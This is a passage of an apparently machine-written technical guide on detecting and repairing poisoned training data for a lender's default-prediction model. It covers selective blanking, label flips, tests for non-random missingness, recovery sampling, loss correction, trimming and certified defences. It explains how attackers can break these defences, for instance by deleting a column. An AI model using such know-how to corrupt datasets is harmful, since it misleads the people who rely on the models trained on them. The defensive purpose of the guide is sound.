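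Without a reliable outside figure, the lender cannot tell a file that has lost a quarter of its rural borrowers from one that accurately reflects a market with few of them. Earlier versions of the file help only if they date from before the loss, and a second dataset from the same brokers may have the same gap. The test is also impossible if the table has no column for the group. In these cases, the lender should record the group's coverage as unknown and not take the lack of an alarm as evidence that no borrowers are missing.

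### Testing whether blanks are random

The first step in detecting selective blanking is to check whether records with a blank differ from those without one. Suppose 10% of the loans in a table are defaults and 450 incomes are blank. If the blanks are unrelated to anything in the table, about 45 of those 450 loans should be defaults, give or take 6. A count of 200 would show that the blanks are related to the outcome.

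Little's test, published in 1988, extends this comparison to all columns at once. It groups the records by which values are missing and checks whether each group's averages are close to the overall averages. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the formula:

*d*² = Σ *N*ₚ (*x̄*ₚ − *μ*ₚ)ᵀ *Σ*ₚ⁻¹ (*x̄*ₚ − *μ*ₚ)

The sum runs over the patterns of missing values. For each pattern *p*, *N*ₚ is the number of records, *x̄*ₚ contains those records' averages for the columns that are present, *μ*ₚ contains the estimated overall averages of the same columns, and *Σ*ₚ describes how those columns vary together.

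Suppose the lender tests only income and loan amount, and 1,000 of the 10,000 incomes are blank. Loans with a stated income average $12,000, while those without average $10,500. The overall average is $11,850 and the standard deviation is $8,000. The formula then gives

*d*² = (9,000 × 150² + 1,000 × 1,350²) / 8,000² = 31.6

If the blanks were completely random, *d*² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The lender can therefore conclude that the blanks depend on something, but the test does not identify what.

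The test compares averages, so it can miss an attacker who blanks incomes for both very small and very large loans. *Testing MCAR via covariances* (2025) found in simulations with 100 records that the test became much less likely to detect a pattern as the number of columns grew. Skewed columns such as income can also cause false alarms. In *Tests of Missing Completely At Random based on sample covariance matrices* (2024), one version of the test always raised one on data with a long upper tail. Taking logarithms of incomes before the test may help.

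Small tables are also a problem. *Imputing Missing Data in Longitudinal Life-Logging Athlete Data* (2026) uses a related test and treats the result as reliable only when there are at least 500 records, three different patterns of missing values and five expected records in every cell. It also checks whether values tend to go missing together, which can indicate a failed device. A lender that finds income and employment usually blank together should likewise check first for a failed import.

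Another approach is to train a classifier to predict from the other columns whether income is blank. If its AUC on new records is about 0.5, it has found no pattern. *PKLM* (2021) makes this a formal test by comparing the classifier's results with those obtained after shuffling which values are missing. Among tests with an acceptable rate of false alarms, it detected non-random blanks most often on seven of 13 datasets.

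The lender should include the label among the predictors, because the most damaging patterns that SAVAGE found depended on the label and a model without it could miss them. People who build credit models may leave it out by habit, since a credit model cannot use the outcome it predicts as an input.

### Why a pattern does not prove tampering

Ordinary data often has missing values that follow a pattern. Zhu and colleagues examined 398 public census tables, in which more than 1,100 columns had missing values. For each of these columns, they trained a model to use the other columns to predict which values were missing. The model's F1 was above 0.9 for 91% of the columns.

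Many of these gaps probably come from the design of the questionnaire. A census does not ask young children about their occupation, for example, so age predicts that blank perfectly. Some of the scores may also be misleadingly high. If 82% of a column is blank and F1 treats "blank" as the positive class, a model that always predicts "blank" has an F1 of 0.9.

Even so, a predictable pattern is poor evidence of an attack. Suppose someone has tampered with one column in every 100, and 91% of the untampered columns have a predictable pattern. If the lender investigated every column with such a pattern, it would check about 91 columns for each attack it found.

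The lender can interpret a pattern of blanks more easily if it knows what should cause blanks in each column. If staff may skip the income question for loans under $5,000, blanks on those loans need no investigation, but blanks concentrated among defaulters with larger loans do. The lender can also compare blanks between versions of the dataset. If a cell is blank now but held a value last month, the borrower's refusal to answer cannot be the cause.

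### What the remaining data cannot reveal

None of these tests can show whether blanks depend on the missing incomes themselves. In the earlier example, the 1,000 borrowers who left the field empty earned $16,000 on average, but the lender would have received the same file if they had earned as much as everyone else.

*Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) states that, in general, when values are missing not at random, the data cannot identify quantities such as the true average income unless the analyst adds assumptions. *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) describes a 2008 proof by Molenberghs and colleagues that a model in which values are missing at random can fit the observed data as well as one in which they are missing not at random. An analyst can sometimes tell the two models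 apart by assuming, for example, that incomes follow a particular distribution, but the data can't confirm that assumption either.

*On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) gives a partial exception, showing that some specific explanations for missing values have testable consequences, including some in which the values are missing not at random. One of its examples has two yes-or-no columns, both with gaps. Describing every possible pattern in the observed data takes eight numbers, but the proposed explanation has only seven adjustable numbers, so it rules out some patterns. The explanation is wrong if the data shows one of those patterns, but it may be wrong even if the data doesn't, because other explanations could produce the same data.

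The lender therefore has to argue from how the data was collected. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates the statistical definition into conditions on causes, which people find easier to judge. One condition is that a value is unrelated to whether it is missing, once the analyst accounts for the other columns.

Because of this condition, deleting one column can make missing values in another worse. Suppose staff often skip the income question for self-employed borrowers, who tend to earn less. As long as the table records employment, the lender can compare self-employed borrowers with one another, and the missing incomes are missing at random. If someone deletes the employment column, the incomes become missing not at random, even though the income column hasn't changed, because low incomes are now more likely to be blank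 for a reason the table no longer contains.

### Data valuation against blanked values

Koyuncu and colleagues tested whether discarding the records that scored lowest in data valuation, described in the previous section, could undo their blanking attacks. They knew of no valuation method for incomplete records, so they filled each blank with its column's mean before calculating the scores. They used the version of the attack designed against analysts who drop incomplete rows.

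The defence counted as a success if the attacked attribute became statistically significant again. On the California housing data, the KNN-Shapley method succeeded only after discarding 30% of the records. On the wine data, the LAVA method failed even after discarding 50%, although the average p-value fell to nearly 0.1.

The success on the housing data was also limited. The model's weights were still six to seven times closer to the attacker's target than to the weights from complete data. Median income was significant again, but its estimated importance was still misleading.

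Discarding 30% would remove 1,800 of the lender's 6,000 training loans. These methods were designed to find harmful records that an attacker had added. A record with a blanked income is genuine, and mean imputation makes its income look average, so little may distinguish it from other records. Scoring the records also can't restore the missing values, which cause the harm.

### Recovering a sample of the missing values

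The lender can settle the question by drawing a random sample of the loans with blank incomes, looking up the actual incomes in payslips or tax documents, and comparing them with the values its imputation method filled in. If the method is sound, the differences should average close to zero.

The number of incomes to recover depends on the size of the error the lender wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an average error of *δ* at the usual 5% significance level,

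*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the differences between true and imputed incomes. When the sample is a large part of all the blanks, the lender can divide *n* by 1 + *n*/*N*, where *N* is the number of blanks. The table assumes that *σ* is $20,000 and that 1,000 of the 10,000 incomes are blank.

| Average error in the imputed incomes | Resulting error in the overall average | Incomes to recover if blanks are very numerous | Incomes to recover out of 1,000 blanks |
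|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $250 | 502 | 335 |
| $5,000 | $500 | 126 | 112 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 32 | 31 |

Looking up 112 incomes at ten minutes each would take about 19 hours. A better imputation method reduces the work. If the lender can predict half of the variance in income from the other columns, *σ* falls to about $14,000 and the sample sizes in the third column halve.

An attack can also distort one group while leaving the average error small, so the lender should compare recovered incomes with visible ones separately for defaulters and for borrowers who repaid. In the earlier example with 100 applicants, an attacker blanked the incomes of 15 low-income defaulters. Five of the ten defaulters whose incomes remained visible had low incomes. If the lender recovered ten of the missing incomes, all ten would be low. The chance of that would be about 1 in 1,000 if defaulters' missing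 incomes were as likely to be low as their visible ones.

Noonan, Adediran and colleagues (2022), in *An integrated approach to test for missing not at random*, develop a test that uses the recovered values and accounts for the other columns. For the loan table, a simple version would fit this logistic regression:

ln(odds that income is blank) = *λ*₀ + *λ*₁ × loan amount + *ψ* × income

If *ψ* is zero, the blanks do not depend on income once the model accounts for loan amount. If *ψ* is −0.05 for each $1,000 of income, every extra $1,000 lowers the odds of a blank by about 5%. The lender cannot estimate *ψ* from the original file, which has no incomes for the blank records, but can do so with the recovered values. To find attacks like the one on low-income defaulters, the lender can add the label to the model, along with a term that combines it with income.

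Noonan and colleagues warn that a small random sample may be spread too thinly to detect anything. The lender can instead sample at random within one range, such as loans under $5,000, if it also uses visible incomes only from that range. They prove that with logistic regression, restricting the range this way changes *λ*₀ but not *ψ*. The proof doesn't cover a convenience sample, such as the borrowers who answer the phone first.

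Borrowers who refused to state their income the first time may refuse again. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022), which concerns health records, therefore recommends a different method for the second attempt, such as a telephone call or a detailed review of the patient's chart. It also requires the follow-up to include every group of people with missing data.

Failed lookups can bias a random sample. Suppose the lender selects 126 loans but cannot find the incomes for 26 of them. If those 26 borrowers earn $20,000 less on average than the other 100, the average of the recovered incomes is about $4,100 higher than the average for all 126, which is nearly as large as the $5,000 error the sample was meant to detect.

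The documents can also show when a value went missing. If the borrower left the income question empty on the application form, the value was never collected. If the form states an income of $20,000 and the table has a blank, the value was lost later. The lender can then look for the import or user account that handled the affected loans and check whether it also removed values from other loans.

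## Repairing the dataset or training in spite of the damage

Once the lender suspects corruption, it can repair the data, use a training method that tolerates errors, or do both. The table compares six options.

| Option | What speaks for it | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | Brings back the original labels and values without a review | Honest changes made since then | The corruption may be older than the oldest copy |
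| Relabel | Keeps every record | About 23 minutes per loan | Reviewers make mistakes, and a detector may not send them the flipped labels |
| Delete flagged records | Needs no correct answer | Sound records that the detector flagged by mistake | It can remove a rare group |
| Impute missing values | Keeps incomplete records | Little computing time | The visible values may be a poor guide to the hidden ones |
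| Collect again | Can supply data that no copy contains | Money and often years | A new collection from the same source may have the same gap |
| Train with a tolerant method | Needs little or no review | Some accuracy | An attacker can break its assumptions |

### Changing the data

Suppose someone altered 300 labels in a lender's dataset on March 10 and the lender notices in June. A backup from March 9 has the right labels but lacks three months of new loans and corrections. If the lender has a complete change log, it can restore that backup and reapply every change except those made by the suspect account. It also has to redo any work based on the altered file, such as imputing missing values.

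*Relabelling.* Reviewing the 875 loans flagged in the earlier example would take about 335 hours and leave 100 of the 500 flips undetected. Relabelling all 10,000 loans might not help much more. If three officers vote on each label and the majority is still wrong 2.8% of the time, 280 of the new labels will be wrong. A table of that size with a 3% flip rate has only 300 wrong labels to begin with, so full relabelling is worthwhile only if the flip rate is well above the reviewers' error rate.

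Deleting the seven flipped records from the group of 40 self-employed borrowers would leave 19 defaults and 14 repaid loans, enough for the model to predict default again. But the detector flagged the 19 correct defaults instead. If the lender deletes those, the remaining 21 borrowers in the group will all be labeled as having repaid, which is worse than the damage from the attack.

Deletion also removes a disproportionate share of records from rare groups, because a detector has few similar records to compare them with. If it wrongly flags 30% of the 200 loans to seasonal workers, automatic deletion removes 60 of them.

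The lender can make imputation harder to exploit by basing the imputed values on those it has recovered. Suppose it looks up ten of the 15 blanked incomes in the example with 100 applicants. If all ten are $20,000 and it fills in the same figure for the other five, it gets the true default rates of 40% and 10%.

The lender can collect some of the missing data again. It can rebuild a deleted missed-payments column from its accounting system. Re-entering 200 deleted records of loans to seasonal workers would take about 77 hours at the usual review speed. If the lender has never lent to seasonal workers, however, it must make new loans to them and wait to see who repays.

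### Correcting the loss for known error rates

The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes several ways to adjust training for wrong labels. Reweighting gives doubtful records less influence. Label refurbishment replaces each label with a mixture of the recorded label and the model's prediction. Loss correction adjusts the loss using the known error rates of the labels.

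Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, give two versions. Both use the matrix of class-conditional error rates introduced earlier, here called *T*. With the loan example's rates of 80% and 1% for the label "default", a borrower with a true default risk *p* has this chance of a recorded default:

0.80*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) = 0.01 + 0.79*p*

In a group with a true default risk of 60%, 48.4% of the loans are recorded as defaults, so ordinary training estimates the risk at 48.4% and the model predicts repayment. *Forward correction* passes the model's estimate *p* through the formula before comparing it with the recorded labels. The best fit then satisfies 0.01 + 0.79*p* = 0.484, which gives *p* = 60%.

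*Backward correction* changes the loss instead, multiplying the losses for the two labels by the inverse of *T*. If the model gives a loan a 60% risk, the ordinary loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.511 for a default and −ln 0.4 = 0.916 for a repaid loan. The corrected losses are

- recorded default: (0.99 × 0.511 − 0.20 × 0.916) / 0.79 = 0.408
- recorded as repaid: (0.80 × 0.916 − 0.01 × 0.511) / 0.79 = 0.921

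A true default is labeled as a default 80% of the time and as repaid 20% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.8 × 0.408 + 0.2 × 0.921 = 0.511. This equals the loss it would have with a correct label. The same holds for repaid loans, so the errors cancel on average.

A corrected loss can also be negative, which can make training less stable. For example, at a predicted risk of 95%, the corrected loss for a recorded default is about −0.69. Forward correction generally did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments.

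The main difficulty is finding *T*. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from "perfect examples", cases that certainly belong to one class. If some borrowers were certain to default, the file would show 80% of them as defaults, which is the rate in the matrix. But no attribute in the loan table makes default certain. If the riskiest borrowers default 90% of the time, the file shows 72% of them as defaults, and the method would use 72% instead of 80%. The lender would do better to estimate the rates from its reference set.

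### Trimming the records that fit worst

Trimming doesn't require knowing the error rates. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version for linear regression called TRIM. It fits a model to a random subset of the records, then refits it to the records with the smallest errors, repeating this second step until the loss stops changing.

Suppose four loans have interest rates of 6%, 7%, 7% and 8%, an attacker adds a false one at 20%, and the model predicts one rate for all loans. TRIM might start with 6%, 7%, 8% and 20%, whose average is 10.25%. The false loan is 9.75 points from this average and the others are at most 4.25 points away, so TRIM drops the false loan. The average of the other four is 7%. The false loan still has the largest error in the next round, so TRIM keeps the same four loans and stops.

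Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on data about medical dosing, house prices and interest rates from the lending platform Lending Club. Their attacker added false records with freely chosen attributes and outcomes, which made up 4% to 20% of the training data. One attack raised the squared error of a house-price model 60-fold. RANSAC, an older method that fits models to random samples, left the error at 4.7 times the original. With TRIM, the error was within 1% of the clean model's in nearly every case, and in one case 6% lower.

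The lender has to tell TRIM how many records are false, and true records must outnumber false ones. Some false records stay in if the lender sets the number too low, and TRIM discards good ones if it is too high. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) also argues that TRIM's running time could grow exponentially in the worst case, although Jagielski and colleagues never needed more than a few dozen rounds.

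These results do not carry over easily to predicting default. Suppose every borrower's estimated risk is below 50%. Every recorded default then has a larger error than every loan recorded as repaid. Trimming the 5% of the 10,000 loans with the largest errors would remove 500 of the 1,000 defaults and no repaid loans, which would lower the apparent default rate from 10% to 5.3%.

### Which assumptions an attacker breaks

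Loss correction assumes that errors depend only on the true class. Trimming and most filters assume that false records fit the model badly or, as *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) puts it, lie far from the clean data. An attacker who chooses the records can violate both assumptions, and Koh and colleagues showed how much damage records that get past filters can do.

For example, the seven flips among 40 borrowers change only about 1.2% of the 600 defaults in the training set, so a matrix for the whole set barely corrects the group's risk. The next table shows the group as if the model had fitted it separately.

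| Treatment | Defaults left | Repaid loans left | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 26 | 14 | 65% |
| Seven flips, no repair | 19 | 21 | 47.5% |
| Loss correction with rates for the whole table | 19 | 21 | 48.1% |
| Trimming the seven largest errors | 12 | 21 | 36% |
| Deleting the 19 flagged loans | 0 | 21 | 0% |
| Relabelling all 40 from payment histories | 26 | 14 | 65% |

Only relabelling restores the right prediction, because it brings in information from outside the file.

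### What a certificate guarantees

Some training methods come with a certificate, a proof that a particular prediction would stay the same if any *k* or fewer training labels were changed. The lender therefore doesn't have to guess which labels an attacker would change. The proof also applies to existing damage, so if the lender trains on a file that already contains up to *k* flips, a certified prediction matches the one the correct labels would have produced.

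A certified prediction can still be wrong. A model that always predicts repayment would make the same predictions after any number of flips. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test cases that the model predicts correctly with a certificate for at least *k* flips.

### Adding random flips on purpose

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, start from the idea of training many models, each on a copy of the data with every label flipped at random with probability *q*. The models then vote. If nearly all of them agree in spite of the random flips, a few deliberate ones cannot change the result. When a share *p* of the vote goes to the winner, the prediction survives up to *r* flips, where

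*r* = ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / (2(1 − 2*q*) ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)))

rounded down. With *q* at 30%, a 90% majority certifies one flip, a 99% majority certifies four and a 99.9999% majority certifies 18. Raising *q* lowers the majority needed for a given number of flips, but it also makes the models disagree more.

Measuring a majority of 99.9999% by sampling would require training millions of models. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using linear models, whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. They can then calculate a lower limit for *p* without training any models on noisy copies of the data.

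They tested the method on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. An attacker who targeted one test photograph at a time could change an ordinary model's prediction for more than 99% of them, using up to 23 label flips for each. The smoothed model's certified accuracy against 23 flips was 81.3%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels.

The protection reduced ordinary accuracy. On handwritten 1s and 7s, accuracy fell from 99.1% for the unprotected model to 94.5% for the smoothed one. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider guarantees for individual predictions especially useful in decisions such as loans, where high average accuracy does not help a person whose case the model gets wrong.

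### Separate models that vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training records into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. It sorts the records by their attributes before dividing them, so flipping a label cannot move a record to another part and affects only one model.

Suppose the lender trains 250 models, and 160 predict default for an applicant while 90 predict repayment. In the worst case, every flip moves one vote from default to repayment, which reduces the lead by two. After 34 flips the vote is 126 to 124. After 35 it is tied at 125 each. The prediction therefore tolerates

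(160 − 90) / 2 = 35 flips

if ties go to default, or 34 if they go to repayment. The attack on the 40 borrowers used seven flips, so it could not have changed this result.

The next table gives Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The third column is the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Images | Models | Flips certified | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
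|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 485 | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 124 | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 25 | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| Traffic signs | 400 | 176 | 95.8% | 83.6% |

A certificate can be at most half the number of models, so adding models allows larger certificates but leaves each model fewer labels to learn from. The vote stays accurate here partly because all the models share features learned from the full set of images without their labels. Sharing these features is safe only if nobody has tampered with the images.

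Dividing the lender's data would do more harm. Splitting 6,000 loans into 250 parts gives each model 24 loans, with an average of 2.4 defaults. About 20 of the models would have no defaults in their training data. Most of the models might vote "repaid" for nearly everyone, which would produce large certificates for useless predictions.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each record in several models, which improves the guarantees.

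### Exact certificates for neural networks

Voting certificates are conservative because they treat a single flipped label as always enough to change a model's vote. An exact certificate gives the largest number of flips guaranteed not to change a prediction.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) derives the first exact certificate against label poisoning for neural networks. An extremely wide network, trained in a certain way, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine. The attacker's nested problem can therefore be replaced with a single optimization problem, which standard software can use to determine whether any allowed set of flips changes a prediction.

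They applied this to graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. One test used two classes from Cora-ML, a network of research papers, with only 20 labelled examples. When a single set of flips was chosen to change as many predictions as possible across a group of test papers, a standard graph neural network kept 86% of its predictions after one flip, 56% after two and 47% after three. With four flips, no prediction could be certified individually, but any single set of flips was certain to leave more than 40% of the group's predictions unchanged.

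The calculation can become exponentially harder as labels are added, so it works for at most a few hundred labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) makes it much faster by using very strong regularization, which gives every training record a fixed weight that depends only on its similarity to the new case.

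Suppose the similar loans recorded as defaults have weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and those recorded as repaid have weights of 0.3 and 0.2. Default leads by 1.9 to 0.5, a margin of 1.4. Flipping the loan with the largest weight, 0.5, reduces the margin by 1.0 to 0.4, so the prediction survives any single flip. Also flipping a loan with weight 0.4 reduces the margin by another 0.8, which reverses the prediction.

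On CIFAR-10, this method certified some correct predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi's certified none beyond 500. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined exact certificates with voting. In one CIFAR-10 test, the median number of flips certified was 219 with ten models voting and only 173 with 1,000. Splitting the data into many parts may therefore lose robustness that a single well-regularized model already has.

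These guarantees are exact for infinitely wide networks. For real networks they are approximate, but the approximation improves with width. They are also exact for the support vector machine itself, so a lender could use that instead of a network. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a label-flipping certificate that also works on large graphs.

### Why removing a column defeats the guarantee

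All these label certificates assume that the attributes are correct. A second version of Levine and Feizi's method covers attackers who add or delete whole records. It assigns each record to a part based on its contents, so adding or deleting one record affects only one model. A vote of 160 to 90 then tolerates about 35 deletions. Changing a record counts as one deletion and one addition, so the same vote tolerates only about 17 changed records.

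Removing a column changes all 6,000 training records, and each changed record counts as one deletion and one addition, for a total of 12,000. All 250 models lose the column, and they may all change their votes in the same direction. Using more models does not help, because they would lack the column too.

The guarantee covers selective blanking if it affects few enough records and the lender fills in the blanks separately for each model. If the lender fills them in with the average income from the whole table, one blanked income changes the value that every model receives.

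Removing a group usually exceeds the limit too. The training set has about 120 loans to seasonal workers, far more than 35. Protecting against removals also lowers accuracy more than protecting against label flips does. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, the median certified limit was only nine added or deleted images, and accuracy was 70%.

*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) presents a method for checking whether a decision tree's prediction could change under data errors the user specifies, such as missing records from one group or flipped labels in that group. If a leaf contains 30 repaid loans and 10 defaults, adding up to 19 missing defaults would leave repaid loans in the majority. A full certificate also requires checking whether those records would have changed how the tree divides the data.

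*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) covers attackers who change attributes and labels together, but it limits how much they can change the attributes in each record. Deleting an informative column could easily exceed that limit.

### Matching the repair to the damage and the stakes

The lender can compare the cost of a repair with the cost of the mistakes it should prevent. Suppose a missed default costs $6,000 and the model screens loans that include 1,000 defaults a year. Raising recall by one percentage point then saves $60,000 a year. Reviewing 875 flagged loans at $40 an hour costs about $13,400, so the review is worthwhile even if it improves recall by only a quarter of a point.

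The next table suggests responses for two uses of the model, choosing which borrowers receive a payment reminder (low stakes) and deciding who gets a loan (high stakes). The 1% and 5% limits are rough starting points, which the lender should adjust to its own costs.

| What the checks suggest | Payment reminders | Loan decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of labels wrong, with no pattern | Train with ordinary regularization | Relabel the flagged loans, then train |
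| 1% to 5% wrong, random within each class | Use loss correction | Relabel the flagged loans and check a sample of the others |
| Errors concentrated in one group or one person's work | Relabel that part of the table | Restore or relabel that part, and keep the old model until this is done |
| A useful column or many values missing | Impute the values, or train without the column | Rebuild them from documents, or use imputation that a recovered sample supports |
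| A whole group missing | Do not use the model for that group | Have loan officers decide for that group until the lender has collected new data |
| More than 5% wrong, or no reliable estimate | Restore an earlier version or relabel | Stop training until the lender has restored, relabelled or replaced the data |

Loss correction may be unreliable if the lender has relabelled only the flagged loans. The remaining errors are labels that the detector scored as plausible, so they are probably no longer random within each class.

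Certificates are most useful when the lender expects few flips and can accept some loss of accuracy. At a flip rate of 3%, the training set contains about 180 flips, but a vote among 250 models can certify a prediction against at most 125. After any repair, the lender should retrain the model and test it on the reference set, separately for each group.

The next reviewer also needs a record of the repair. This example covers the review of 875 flagged loans.

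| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions | Hashes of the file before and after the repair, and where the lender keeps both |
| Reason | The detector's settings, and the reference-set result that led to the review |
| Changes | Loan number, old and new label, reviewers' names and document consulted for each of the 400 corrections |
| Deletions and imputed values | None; otherwise, counts by group and label, with a mark on every imputed cell |
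| Assumptions | Error rates used for loss correction, or the number and kind of changes that a certificate covers |
| Damage that may remain | Three errors in a sample of 300 unflagged loans, which suggests about 90 in all, with a plausible range of 20 to 260 |
| Affected models | Every model trained or selected on the old file, and whether the lender has retrained it |
| Open questions | Whether the account that changed the labels also altered incomes |
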